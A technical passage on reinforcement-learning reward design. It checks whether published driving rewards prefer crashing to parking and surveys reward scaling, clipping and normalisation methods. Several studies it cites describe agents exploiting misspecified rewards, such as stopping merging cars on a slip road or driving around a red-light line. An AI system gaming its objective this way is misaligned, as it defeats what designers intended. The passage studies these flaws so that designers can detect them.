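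### Nine published reward functions

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. These calculations can be done with the reward functions in nine of the ten. In the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, first CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving on navigation commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
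| Town driving along a computed route | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving with action repeat | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| High-level manoeuvres | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | about 670 | 0 | about 1,355 |
| Race driving | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

CARLA is a widely used driving simulator. The race-driving task is a video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

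Seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash above staying parked. Most of them reward the car for speed or distance at every step but penalize a collision only once. In the task with navigation commands, a car at 60 km/h gets 60 points per 0.1-second step. Knox and colleagues put the total penalty for the crash at 1,100 points, with 100 for the collision and 1,000 for a second in the opposite lane. The car makes up for that in less than two seconds of driving. In the task with action repeat, making up for the crash takes about a fifth of a second.

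These seven functions have no indifference point between 0 and 1, because even a policy that crashes halfway through every trip scores higher than one that never sets off.

LeTS-Drive has the strictest of the nine reward functions. Its car loses 0.1 points per 0.1-second step and another 0.1 whenever it accelerates or brakes. The penalty for a collision at v metres per second is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points. At the average speed of 1.35 m/s, this is 2,326 points, and the penalties from the first half of the trip bring the crash return to about −2,342. Knox and colleagues print −515.71 instead, which is the return for a collision at zero speed. Their indifference point of 0.9617 fits −2,342, so the misprint didn't affect their result of 1.02 km per collision. A crash return of −515.71 would have led to 0.20 km.

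The LeTS-Drive result also depends on the episode limit. A parked car loses 120 points because episodes stop after 120 seconds. With a 60-second limit, the distance would rise to about 3.2 km per collision. With a 30-second limit, the parked car would score −30, which is higher than even the successful drive's score.

Knox and colleagues compare these distances with estimates for American drivers. The United States lets people drive at 16 but prohibits drunk driving, so the risk it tolerates should lie between that of a sober teenage driver and that of a drunk one. Under all nine reward functions, driving only as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old is enough to rank above parking. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving ranks above parking at up to about 2,000 times the crash rate they estimate for that teenager, which is roughly one collision per 2,000 km.

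The comparison is rough. The human figures cover collisions reported to the police, whereas a simulator may count a light touch. Crowds and intersections are also more dangerous per kilometre than an average road. But together these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 to make even the strictest reward consistent with the human figures.

### The case for small penalties

Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. An untrained agent crashes often, so a large penalty can teach it not to move. It then gathers no driving experience and never improves.

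In the intersection task, if the car gets across on half of its attempts, driving scores better than staying parked only when the collision penalty is below 2.7. That limit rises to 8.1 at a success rate of 80 per cent and to 179 at 99 per cent. To match the drunk teenager's 2,000 km per collision, the penalty would have to be about 180,000, and nearly every policy a beginner might try would then score worse than staying parked.

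Knox and colleagues accept that a learner can get stuck this way but reject small penalties as the solution. They propose starting training with a policy that already drives reasonably well, adding separate shaping rewards, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The true reward function stays the same throughout and is used for the final ranking. They call for experiments to show that an agent can learn effectively with a reward function that passes the checks.

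A car can also fail to learn to drive when penalties are small. Jaeger and colleagues trained PPO with the reward function of Roach, an earlier driving system, which adds up terms for speed, position and direction. When they used 1,024 recorded steps instead of 256 for each update of the network, the car learned to stay still on many routes, because it collected the rewards for position and direction without driving. The driving score dropped from 34 to 2. This score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction.

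### A simple reward that fails the first check

Jaeger and colleagues' own system, CaRL, uses

reward per step = route completed × soft penalty factors − T.

The percentages of the route completed add up to 100 over a full trip. Offences such as speeding reduce the reward through soft penalty factors, each between 0 and 1. A collision ends the episode and subtracts T = 1, while running out of time subtracts nothing (T = 0).

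A crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, a parked car 0 and a perfect drive 100. CaRL's reward function therefore scores the crash higher than staying parked, as seven of the nine older reward functions do. Jaeger and colleagues chose a small T so that, early in training, the car would not lose points for starting to drive. They argue that the reward is sound because completing the route without any infraction earns the maximum on both the reward and the driving score.

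The argument holds for a perfect driver, and CaRL also drives fairly well in practice. After 300 million training samples, it reached a driving score of 64 on a CARLA benchmark with 36 routes, compared with 22 for Roach with its published settings. It also had far fewer collisions with pedestrians and vehicles. With the larger updates that had ruined training under Roach's reward, performance under the simple reward rose from 21 to 38.

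But experiments usually compare imperfect drivers, so the order of policies that score below the maximum matters. Suppose policy A completes 95 per cent of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest, while policy B completes 90 per cent and does not set off on the rest. A scores 97.45 and B scores 90, even though only A crashes. B would rank first only if T were above 150. By the shortcut, a standard of one collision per 1,000 routes would need T = 100,000, a thousand times the reward for a whole trip.

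The driving score, CaRL's performance metric, has a similar weakness. A car that crashes halfway along the route keeps part of its 50 points for route completion, while a parked car earns none. So scoring the policies with the benchmark's metric instead of the training reward doesn't solve the problem, and a paper should report collisions separately.

Rewarding progress in proportion to distance creates another questionable tie. Knox and colleagues imagine one taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50 per cent of the route, and they would tie under CaRL's reward if neither had any infractions. Most passengers would prefer the second service, since they could make other plans from home if their trip was cancelled.

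### Recent reward functions

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving policy by having copies of it drive among each other on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car gains 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, up to eight. It loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is a random weight between 0 and 1 that the policy receives as an input. Because C varies, the simulated traffic includes both cautious and careless drivers.

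At the highest weight, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2 points. Ignoring the small rewards for lane position and movement, a full route earns 2, a crash after four waypoints earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a parked car earns 0. Driving therefore earns the same on average as staying parked if the car completes one third of its routes and crashes after four waypoints on the rest. That is one collision per route length driven, or about 400 metres per collision with waypoints 5 seconds apart. At C = 0.5, the crash earns the same as staying parked, and at lower weights it earns more.

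These calculations don't predict how often a trained car will crash. Sisask and colleagues based their reward on the one used by Gigaflow, a larger system that went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in its own tests. Their better model had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow on three CARLA benchmarks. If a car can learn to arrive without crashing, arriving safely earns more than crashing even when the penalty is small. In training, a crash with a weight of at least 0.5 also ended the car's run, so it earned no later rewards. The indifference point describes which risks are worth taking under the reward function when the car can't avoid all risk.

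Two other recent reward functions use larger penalties for collisions but still imply low standards. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car scores 0 and only these terms count, the indifference points are 29 per cent for collisions with vehicles and 38 per cent for collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, equivalent to 0.9 and 1.1 routes per collision. The reward for progress along the road would lower both indifference points.

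*SceneFactory* (2026), a simulator for many vehicles at once, deducts 6 points for a collision and 0.05 for every step below 1 m/s. The idle penalty is there to keep cars from learning to stop and wait. But after 120 slow steps, a waiting car has lost as many points as it would in a collision. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road for longer than that, and the car has no way around it, driving into the lorry loses fewer points than waiting.

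*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) warns about this situation. Dividing the collision penalty by the waiting penalty per second gives the time at which the two are equal. In the intersection task, waiting loses 0.05 points per second, so 200 seconds of waiting matches the collision penalty of 10. An episode limit of 20 or 60 seconds hides the problem, but a longer simulation with the same reward function could reveal it.

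Their review also criticises penalties that ignore the severity of a collision. A fixed penalty is the same for a scrape in a car park as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. A penalty that grows with speed, as in LeTS-Drive, avoids this, but its indifference point depends on the speed of the crash. If everything else stays the same, that point is 1.02 km per collision at 1.35 m/s and about 45 km at 10 m/s. An experimenter should therefore repeat the calculation for a slow and a fast crash.

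Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining the collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as a short time to collision. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another option, a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car collects that bonus until the episode limit, so adding it means recalculating all three returns. In the nuPlan simulator, every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car arrives early, so CaRL's designers added a constant survival bonus, which keeps the car careful after arrival.

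### Choosing a penalty

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the relative magnitudes come from outside the experiment. Some of the necessary figures already exist, such as the value of $11.6 million per statistical life that the US Department of Transportation used for 2020 to weigh small changes in the risk of death.

Suppose one collision in 500 kills someone and the average collision causes $10,000 of other damage. The average collision then costs $23,200 for deaths + $10,000 for other damage = $33,200. If a completed trip is worth $20 more than a cancelled one, the shortcut gives 33,200/20 = 1,660 trips per collision. For trips of 10 km, that is 16,600 km per collision.

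Every number in this example except the value of a life is invented, and a real calculation would need evidence for each. But readers can judge whether a figure such as $20 per trip is reasonable, which they can't do for a collision penalty of 10 without knowing the size of all the other rewards.

### Comparing other kinds of behaviour

The three standard trips can miss mistakes that involve neither a crash nor a parked car. Knox and colleagues recommend taking an example of bad behaviour, changing as little as possible to correct it, and calculating the return for each version. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

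Sisask and colleagues found a missing penalty at traffic lights. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and a car receives a penalty for touching it. Some cars learned to drive around the line in the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Comparing the reward for waiting at the line with the reward for driving around it would have revealed the problem.

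In the other 84 per cent or so, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the intersection, but the training reward didn't penalise it. Checking a reward against the final performance metric therefore means comparing their definitions of each offence as well as their weights.

Roach's reward function produced the opposite problem, cars that waited at green lights. It rewards a car for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Suppose the speed term gives 1 point per step for a perfect match and 0.25 for standing still when the car should be moving. If the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, with ten steps per second, a car that never moves gets 300 + 12.5 = 312.5 of a possible 350 points, or 89 per cent, without the risk of crossing the intersection. Jaeger and colleagues report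 that in many training runs the cars eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but under the final policies they still approached them unusually slowly.

CaRL's reward avoids this because a route contains only 100 points in total, and standing still earns none of them.

### Mistakes that appear only with a stronger learner

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when a learner optimises a slightly wrong reward. They trained policies on nine altered reward functions, four of them for traffic control, and scored each policy on the original reward. The original traffic reward favoured short travel times and gentle driving.

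Setting the acceleration penalty too low did no harm, but setting the lane-change penalty too low led to policies that scored poorly on the true objective. The designer therefore can't judge a wrong weight by its size alone, because its effect depends on which policies the agent can choose between, as with speed and effort in the walking example.

In another test, Pan and colleagues replaced travel time with average speed, a seemingly similar measure. The learner controlled cars that had to merge onto a motorway. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which let the motorway traffic keep its speed.

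A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 25 m/s on the motorway and one more wants to join. If it merges, all 21 cars slow to 23 m/s. If it waits on the slip road, the average speed is (20 × 25 + 0)/21 = 23.8 m/s, so waiting ranks first by average speed. Over 1 km, each car takes 43.5 seconds if the new one merges. If the new one waits 300 seconds instead, the average travel time is (20 × 40 + 300)/21 = 52.4 seconds, so merging ranks first by average travel time.

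A test with a small network would not have revealed the flaw, because the small network never found the policy that exploits it. The hand calculation gives the same result for any learner, but someone has to think of the car on the slip road first, so it can't replace watching what trained policies do. Of the nine altered rewards Pan and colleagues tested, five led to a lower true score, and behaviour changed suddenly in four of those five as the network grew.

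### Checking many pairs at once

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, extend the comparison of trips to a large set. A person looks at pairs of recorded episodes and chooses the better one in each. The coefficient measures how well the returns agree with these choices:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in their returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

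The three standard trips form three pairs. The reward functions that rank a crash above parking order two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so their coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The function that only penalizes collisions and leaving the road ranks the crash last but ties parking with success, so its coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. The intersection reward orders all three pairs correctly, so its coefficient is 1.

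Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a task in which a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. All of them could see the returns for each pair of episodes, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward function. Agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient, compared with 20 per cent for the other five designers.

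The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. One of the researchers also supplied all the preferences. The people who saw the coefficient reported a workload about 30 per cent lower than the others did, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

To avoid this labour, Muslimani and colleagues developed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can use to learn a reward function from the person's choices. It did as well as or better than the usual method on Lunar Lander and two simulated robots. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it produced more distinct driving styles that matched different preferences.

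The coefficient uses only the order within each pair, so it doesn't measure acceptable risk unless some pairs contain a gamble. The intersection reward gets a perfect score on the three trips even though it tolerates a crash every 0.11 km. A designer could add a comparison between a parked car and a policy that crashes on one crossing in ten. The intersection reward ranks the policy higher, with an expected return of −0.29 against −1 for the parked car, so it would get this pair wrong for a designer who would rather leave the car parked.

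## Choosing the reward scale for the learning algorithm

Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change which algorithm scores higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) reported an average return of 5,037 for DDPG and 3,043 for PPO on the HalfCheetah running task. In a separate test on the same task, DDPG failed to learn when its training rewards were multiplied by constants below 0.01. Dividing every reward by 1,000 would therefore probably have put PPO first.

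### How the factor affects the networks

DDPG and PPO are actor-critic algorithms, which train two neural networks, an actor that is the policy and a critic that estimates values. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate V(s) and a target such as r + γV(s′). If all rewards become 100 times larger, so do the correct values. An untrained critic usually gives estimates near zero, so its first errors are about 100 times larger and its squared errors about 10,000 times larger. The gradient, which measures how the squared error responds to a small change in each weight, is also about 100 times larger.

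Larger gradients aren't always a problem. Suppose the critic's estimate is a single weight, and each update moves the weight by the learning rate times the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update closes a tenth of the gap, whether the target is 1 or 100. In a deep network, however, weights multiply each other. If the estimate is w₁ × w₂ and the two weights are equal, both have to reach √y to match a target of y. Near that solution, the estimate reacts so strongly to each weight that ordinary gradient descent is stable only if

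learning rate < 1/y.

A rate of 0.1 is safe for a target of 1 but ten times too high for a target of 100.

Most current programs use the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. Multiplying every gradient by the same factor therefore has almost no effect on the update, and each weight moves by roughly the learning rate each time. But the distance to the target still depends on the reward scale. With a learning rate of 0.001, the single-weight critic needs about 1,000 updates to reach a target of 1 and about 100,000 to reach a target of 100. With a target of 0.01, each update changes the estimate by about a tenth of the target, so the estimate keeps jumping around it.

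The actor is less sensitive to reward scale than the critic. Its gradient is proportional to the advantage, the amount by which an action turned out better than expected. As Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *ANS*, Adam cancels a common factor in this gradient but not in the critic's targets. Changing the reward scale can reverse the direction of a critic update. If the critic's estimate is 5 and the target is 3, the estimate should fall, but if larger rewards raise the target to 30, it should rise. Changing the learning rate can't reverse an update, so it can't fully replace choosing a reward scale.

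Many programs also clip gradients, which means that if the gradient across all weights is longer than a set limit, they shrink it to that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the actor's part of the gradient has length 0.3 and the critic's part has length 0.4. The combined length is 0.5, so the program leaves the gradient unchanged. If the rewards grow 100 times and only the critic's part grows with them, the combined length is about 40. The program then multiplies the whole gradient by 0.0125, which reduces the actor's part to less than 0.004. Adam can compensate for a steady reduction but not for one that varies from batch to batch.

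*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* trained PPO with a constant c subtracted from every reward, using values of c from −0.5 to 1.5. This shifts the critic's targets by −c/(1−γ), which is −100 for c = 1 and γ = 0.99. The resulting critic errors were so large that clipping shrank the updates to both the policy and critic networks, making learning very ineffective.

The effect of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also depends on the reward scale. In the two-weight critic, adding a penalty of 0.005 × (w₁² + w₂²) to half the squared error lowers the best estimate by 0.01, to 0.99 for a target of 1 and to zero for a target of 0.01. An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient also has more influence when rewards are smaller.

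| Algorithm | Where a common factor cancels | Where it remains |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with Adam | Size of the gradient; choice of the highest-valued action | Distance to the value targets |
| DDPG with Adam | Size of the actor's gradient | Critic's targets; weight decay |
| PPO with normalised advantages | Actor's gradient before clipping | Critic's targets; shared gradient clipping; entropy bonus |
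| Soft actor-critic with a fixed entropy weight | Size of the gradients under Adam | Critic's targets; balance between reward and entropy |

### Experiments that changed the scale

Henderson and colleagues tested DDPG on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with five random seeds per setting. They ran each reward scale with and without layer normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network. Multiplying rewards by very small factors seriously harmed learning on both tasks, while factors of 1 and 10 often worked well. Several earlier papers had used 0.1. Layer normalisation changed the effect of the scale, so they suspected that the effect came from deep networks and gradient-based training. The critic also used weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01, which may have contributed to the failures at small scales, although the experiment didn't test this.

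The results were inconsistent across tasks and factors, so they don't identify one best scale. Henderson and colleagues recommend tuning the reward scale whenever DDPG is a baseline.

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) used a much simpler task. An agent starts in the middle of a row of nine states and can move left or right. It loses 1 point for moving left, earns more for moving right the further right it is, and gets another 9 points for reaching the right end. The agent used A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, with tables instead of neural networks. Hessel and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a constant, trained 20 copies of the agent for 5,000 steps each, and scored them on the original rewards.

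A2C's performance fell quickly when the constant was much smaller or larger than 1. The agent used a table instead of a deep network, and value estimates in a table that starts at zero grow in proportion to the rewards. The likely cause is therefore the actor, whose updates became too small or too large. Retuning the learning rate for each scale could also solve this tiny task, but Hessel and colleagues argue that retuning isn't enough for larger ones.

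Wu and colleagues examined how the reward scale affects ReLU units, network units that output zero for any negative input. A unit that outputs zero for every recorded state passes on no gradient and may stop learning. To isolate the scale's effect on the critic, they multiplied the critic's rewards by c and divided its estimates by c before passing them to the actor. On Walker2d, A2C with a factor of 0.5 had more of these inactive units and didn't reach a satisfactory policy. They attribute this to smaller targets, which push down the units' positive outputs and can push some units below zero permanently. They suggest factors of 5 or 10 for such networks, but warn that much larger ones can prevent convergence.

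Large rewards can also make learning inefficient. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (Siraskar, 2020) used DDPG to control a simulated industrial valve with friction and delay. The reward was 1/(error + λ), with a small constant λ to prevent division by zero, and the agent lost 100 points if the flow left its permitted range. Learning was inefficient in trials with rewards in the hundreds, and Siraskar compared the learning curves with Henderson and colleagues' results for a reward scaling factor of 100.

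This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because Siraskar changed many settings across 163 experiments, and the agent learned reliably only after training in stages, with friction and delay increasing at each stage. The constant λ also affects more than the reward scale. The highest possible reward is 1/λ, so a smaller λ makes near-perfect tracking worth more relative to staying within the flow limits. Multiplying all rewards by 0.1 would have made them smaller without changing that balance.

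### Fixed multipliers

The simplest remedy is to train on c × r instead of r. It costs almost no computation, but c becomes another setting to tune. A rough calculation can provide a starting value. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) trained robot policies with a reward equal to the number of steps by which the robot got closer to its goal. If it gets N steps closer at every time step, the discounted return is about N/(1−γ). To bring this near 1, the paper used

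c = (1−γ)/N.

With γ = 0.9 and N = 2, this gives 0.05. The factor helped keep training stable in simulation. According to the paper, because of weight decay, using the factor wasn't equivalent to lowering the learning rate.

A multiplier that suits the start of training may not suit the rest of it. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) divided all rewards by the string length in the string-of-ones task. At a length of 100, the best DDQN policies were competitive with policies derived from theory, but they came from early in training, and performance later diverged. The divergence was worse at lengths of 200 and 300.

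When one network learns several tasks, each task may need its own reward multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to answer a question only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold p. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −p/(1−p). The penalty is 1 point at p = 0.5 but 99 points at p = 0.99, so questions with high thresholds can dominate training. Multiplying each question's rewards by 1−p reduces these penalties to 0.5 and 0.99. Answering is still worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds p, but the questions now influence the network more similarly.

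### Clipping changes the task

Reward clipping replaces r with

max(−1, min(1, r)).

Clipping rewards to a fixed range requires no running statistics and prevents any single reward from producing a very large error. But it also changes the relative sizes of rewards, so it can change which of two policies has the higher return.

Suppose a player can collect either ten items worth 1 point each or two items worth 50 points each. The two large items give the higher raw score, 100 compared with 10. If each reward is clipped to 1, the two large items total only 2, so collecting the ten small items scores higher.

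If the program multiplies all rewards by a common factor before clipping them, the choice of factor affects the task. With a factor of 0.1, the ten small items earn 1 point in total and the two large ones earn 2 after clipping, so the large items again earn more, as they did originally. With a factor of 0.2, the two choices tie. Two experimenters who both report "rewards clipped to 1" may therefore have trained agents on different tasks.

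Siraskar mentions multiplying by 0.1 and clipping to between 0 and 1 as two ways of handling large rewards. In the valve task, they would have very different effects. Clipping would raise the 100-point penalty to zero and give nearly all errors smaller than 1 the same reward of 1.

Clipping remains popular because it often works on Atari. Hessel and colleagues compared three versions of A2C on 57 games, with eight seeds per game. The version with raw rewards performed very poorly, although it used gradient clipping and RMSProp, an optimiser similar to Adam. The version with PopArt, described below, did much better, and the version with clipped rewards did best overall. PopArt was far ahead on some games, such as Centipede, where clipping led to a poor policy. In many Atari games, collecting rewards frequently is a good way to get a high score, so clipping helps for reasons other than scale.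 According to Schaul and colleagues, clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve.

### Dividing by running statistics

An alternative is to measure the size of the returns during training and divide by it. A common version keeps a running discounted return G and trains on

r / (standard deviation of G + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. If all rewards become ten times larger, the standard deviation does too, and the factor cancels. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual reason for such normalisation: it should reduce the need to retune the learning rate for each task.

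The divisor, the standard deviation of returns, changes as the agent learns, so the penalty for the same collision can be 10 units early in training and 1 unit later. When rewards are so rare that nearly all returns are zero, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies small random differences. The agent may then settle on an action because of those differences instead of exploring.

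Dividing by the standard deviation of a small group can also change the relative sizes of advantages in different groups. GRPO, an algorithm for training language models, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *ViRA* (2026) analyses a group of 12 correct attempts, one of which incurs a small extra cost. That attempt gets an advantage of −3.18 whether the cost is 0.001 or 0.1. A cost intended only to break ties can therefore have as much influence as a real mistake in another group. Dividing the whole batch by one number avoids this, because it preserves the ratio between any two advantages.

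PopArt normalises the critic's estimates instead of the rewards. It tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of recent returns, and the network learns a normalised value n(s), from which the program recovers

V(s) = μ + σ × n(s).

When μ and σ change to μ′ and σ′, every estimate would suddenly shift. To prevent this, PopArt adjusts the weights w and the constant b of the network's last layer:

w′ = wσ/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

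Suppose n(s) is 2 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, so V(s) is 2. If the mean rises to 50 and the standard deviation to 10, the adjusted layer gives n(s) = −4.8, and V(s) is still 10 × (−4.8) + 50 = 2. PopArt leaves the rewards unchanged. It also handles a constant offset, because the critic no longer has to learn the mean.

On the nine-state task, PopArt kept A2C working across reward scales spanning several orders of magnitude. PopArt needs access to the network's last layer and adds settings, including how quickly μ and σ change. Fast adaptation can be harmful. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter resets to zero at one million, which gives the agent a single reward of about −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that PopArt's statistics jumped after this reward and performance repeatedly collapsed.

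Their own method, return-based scaling, divides the learning error r + γV(s′) − V(s) by σ, where

σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ) × mean of G².

The program sets γ to zero on the last step of an episode, so Var(γ) is positive even when the discount factor is otherwise constant. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in 100-step episodes with γ = 0.99. The rewards never vary, so their standard deviation is zero and can't be used to scale them. Return-based scaling gives σ ≈ 4.1, because its formula also includes the size of the returns.

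The method estimates σ from all past data, so one unusual reward has less effect, and it has no settings to tune. As safeguards, the program must use a minimum divisor until the agent finds a reward, and it must add a first large reward to the statistics before using that reward in an update.

Schaul and colleagues tested return-based scaling on 57 Atari games, with one seed per game. It made little difference for an agent with a single value estimate, which they attribute mainly to Adam. It improved scores greatly when they trained a network to produce ten estimates at once, using five discount factors and both raw and clipped rewards. Adam receives only the combined gradient of the ten errors, so it can't stop the largest from dominating.

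### Logarithms and bins

DreamerV3, an algorithm from 2023 that learns partly from simulated experience, compresses large value targets with

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

Atari high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Taking ln(1 + score) compresses this range to between 2.4 and 18.3. The critic predicts the compressed value, and the program reverses the formula to recover the original units. Unlike clipping, this method preserves the relative magnitudes of rewards.

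Compression can still distort the estimates of risky actions. Suppose one action always returns 100, while another returns 0 or 1,000 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 500. But a critic that minimises squared error learns the average of the compressed returns, which is about 3.45 and converts back to only 31, so the agent would choose the safe action. The formula also barely changes values near zero, so it can't help with a task whose rewards are very small.

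A categorical critic divides the range of possible returns into bins and predicts a probability for each. In DreamerV3's version, a return of 3 between bins at 0 and 10 becomes a probability of 0.7 for the lower bin and 0.3 for the upper one. The critic learns to match these probabilities, so doubling both the rewards and the bin positions leaves its training unchanged. If the bin positions stay fixed, their range has to suit the task.

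Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, added these methods to PPO, along with DreamerV3's percentile scaling, which divides by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns when that gap exceeds 1. They ran three seeds on each of 57 Atari games and five on each of 35 control tasks.

Without reward clipping, the methods together recovered most of PPO's performance with clipping. Compressing the value targets helped by far the most. The methods made little difference when rewards were clipped, and they made PPO worse on the control tasks, where returns already lie between 0 and 1,000.

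Bins were harmful even with compression. Without compression, Sullivan and colleagues spread 255 bins between −15,000 and 15,000 to cover raw Atari returns, which put neighbouring bins 118 points apart. In a game with a maximum score of 10, one point therefore changed the probabilities by less than one percentage point. With compression, each large bin value is only about 17 per cent higher than the one before.

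### How sensitive current algorithms are

SimbaV2, a version of soft actor-critic, combines a categorical critic with reward scaling. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace each reward with

r / max(√(Var(G) + ε), largest G so far / G_max),

where G is a running discounted return and G_max is the highest return that the bins can represent. Multiplying all rewards by 100 makes both terms in the denominator about 100 times larger, so the factor should cancel almost exactly. The largest return on record never decreases, however, so one freak reward can permanently shrink the others. Anyone who reimplements the method should also check the update for G, which the paper prints as (1−γ)G + r. The usual discounted sum is γG + r, so this is probably a misprint.

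SimbaV2 used the same settings on 57 control tasks and reached an average normalised return of 0.848 after a million samples per task, compared with 0.749 for TD-MPC2. Lee and colleagues also changed the network's normalisation, connections and loss, so the score doesn't measure the benefit of reward scaling alone. TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it, also performs well on various benchmarks with one configuration, according to *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

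No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to multiply all rewards by a range of constants for SimbaV2, TD-MPC2 or DreamerV3 while changing nothing else. Good results with fixed settings are weaker evidence that these algorithms tolerate different reward scales, because many benchmark designers have already standardised the rewards. DreamerV3's formulas suggest that it tolerates large rewards better than small ones. If the gap between the return percentiles is already below 1, dividing all rewards by 100 makes the advantages 100 times smaller, while the entropy bonus stays the same.

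The problem persists in some settings. *ARROW* (2026) trained one actor on several Atari games, using an agent that borrows from DreamerV3. During development, the agent did poorly on games with small rewards, so the researchers multiplied each game's rewards by a fixed number, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. They took these multipliers from earlier runs on single games, so the method requires additional runs. Variants of another game, CoinRun, shared a reward structure and needed no scaling.

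Planning algorithms can also be sensitive to reward scale. UCT, which searches through possible future moves, adds an exploration bonus with a fixed weight to each move's average return. *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (2025) explains that multiplying all rewards by a factor has the same effect as dividing that weight by the same factor. Global Std, one of the paper's alternatives, is designed to be unaffected by reward scale, and it performed best overall in the paper's two-player games.

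A constant added to every reward is harder to correct for than one that multiplies every reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in simulated control tasks that never end, where such an offset can't change the best policy. Almost every combination of task and algorithm failed catastrophically. With γ = 0.99, the offset adds 10,000 to every value. If the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, the differences between values are then at most about 1 per cent of the values themselves, and dividing all the rewards by the same number doesn't change that percentage.

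A better starting estimate for the critic can speed up learning. The Atari game Skiing deducts many points at every step, so a critic that starts near zero greatly overestimates the return. In tests by Schaul and colleagues with three seeds, the critic's average estimate could take 500 million frames to become accurate. When the critic started at the average return instead, the agent learned faster and passed human level within 2 billion frames.

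### Comparing algorithms fairly

Every algorithm in a comparison should get the same tuning effort, including tuning of the reward scale. If the experimenter tries five scales and four learning rates for a new method, DDPG should also get 20 combinations. The two settings should be tested together because the best learning rate depends on the scale. An algorithm that normalises its own rewards may gain nothing from a search over scales, so its 20 trials can go to other settings. The experimenter should then rerun each algorithm's best combination with new random seeds.

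To choose the range of scales, the experimenter can estimate a typical value by multiplying the average reward per step by the effective horizon. A robot that earns 5 points per step with γ = 0.99 has values of around 500, so a factor of 0.002 brings them near 1. Factors of 0.002, 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20 would cover that factor and the larger scales that worked for DDPG. If the algorithm has an entropy bonus with a fixed weight, the experimenter should multiply the weight by the same factor so that all runs optimize the same objective.

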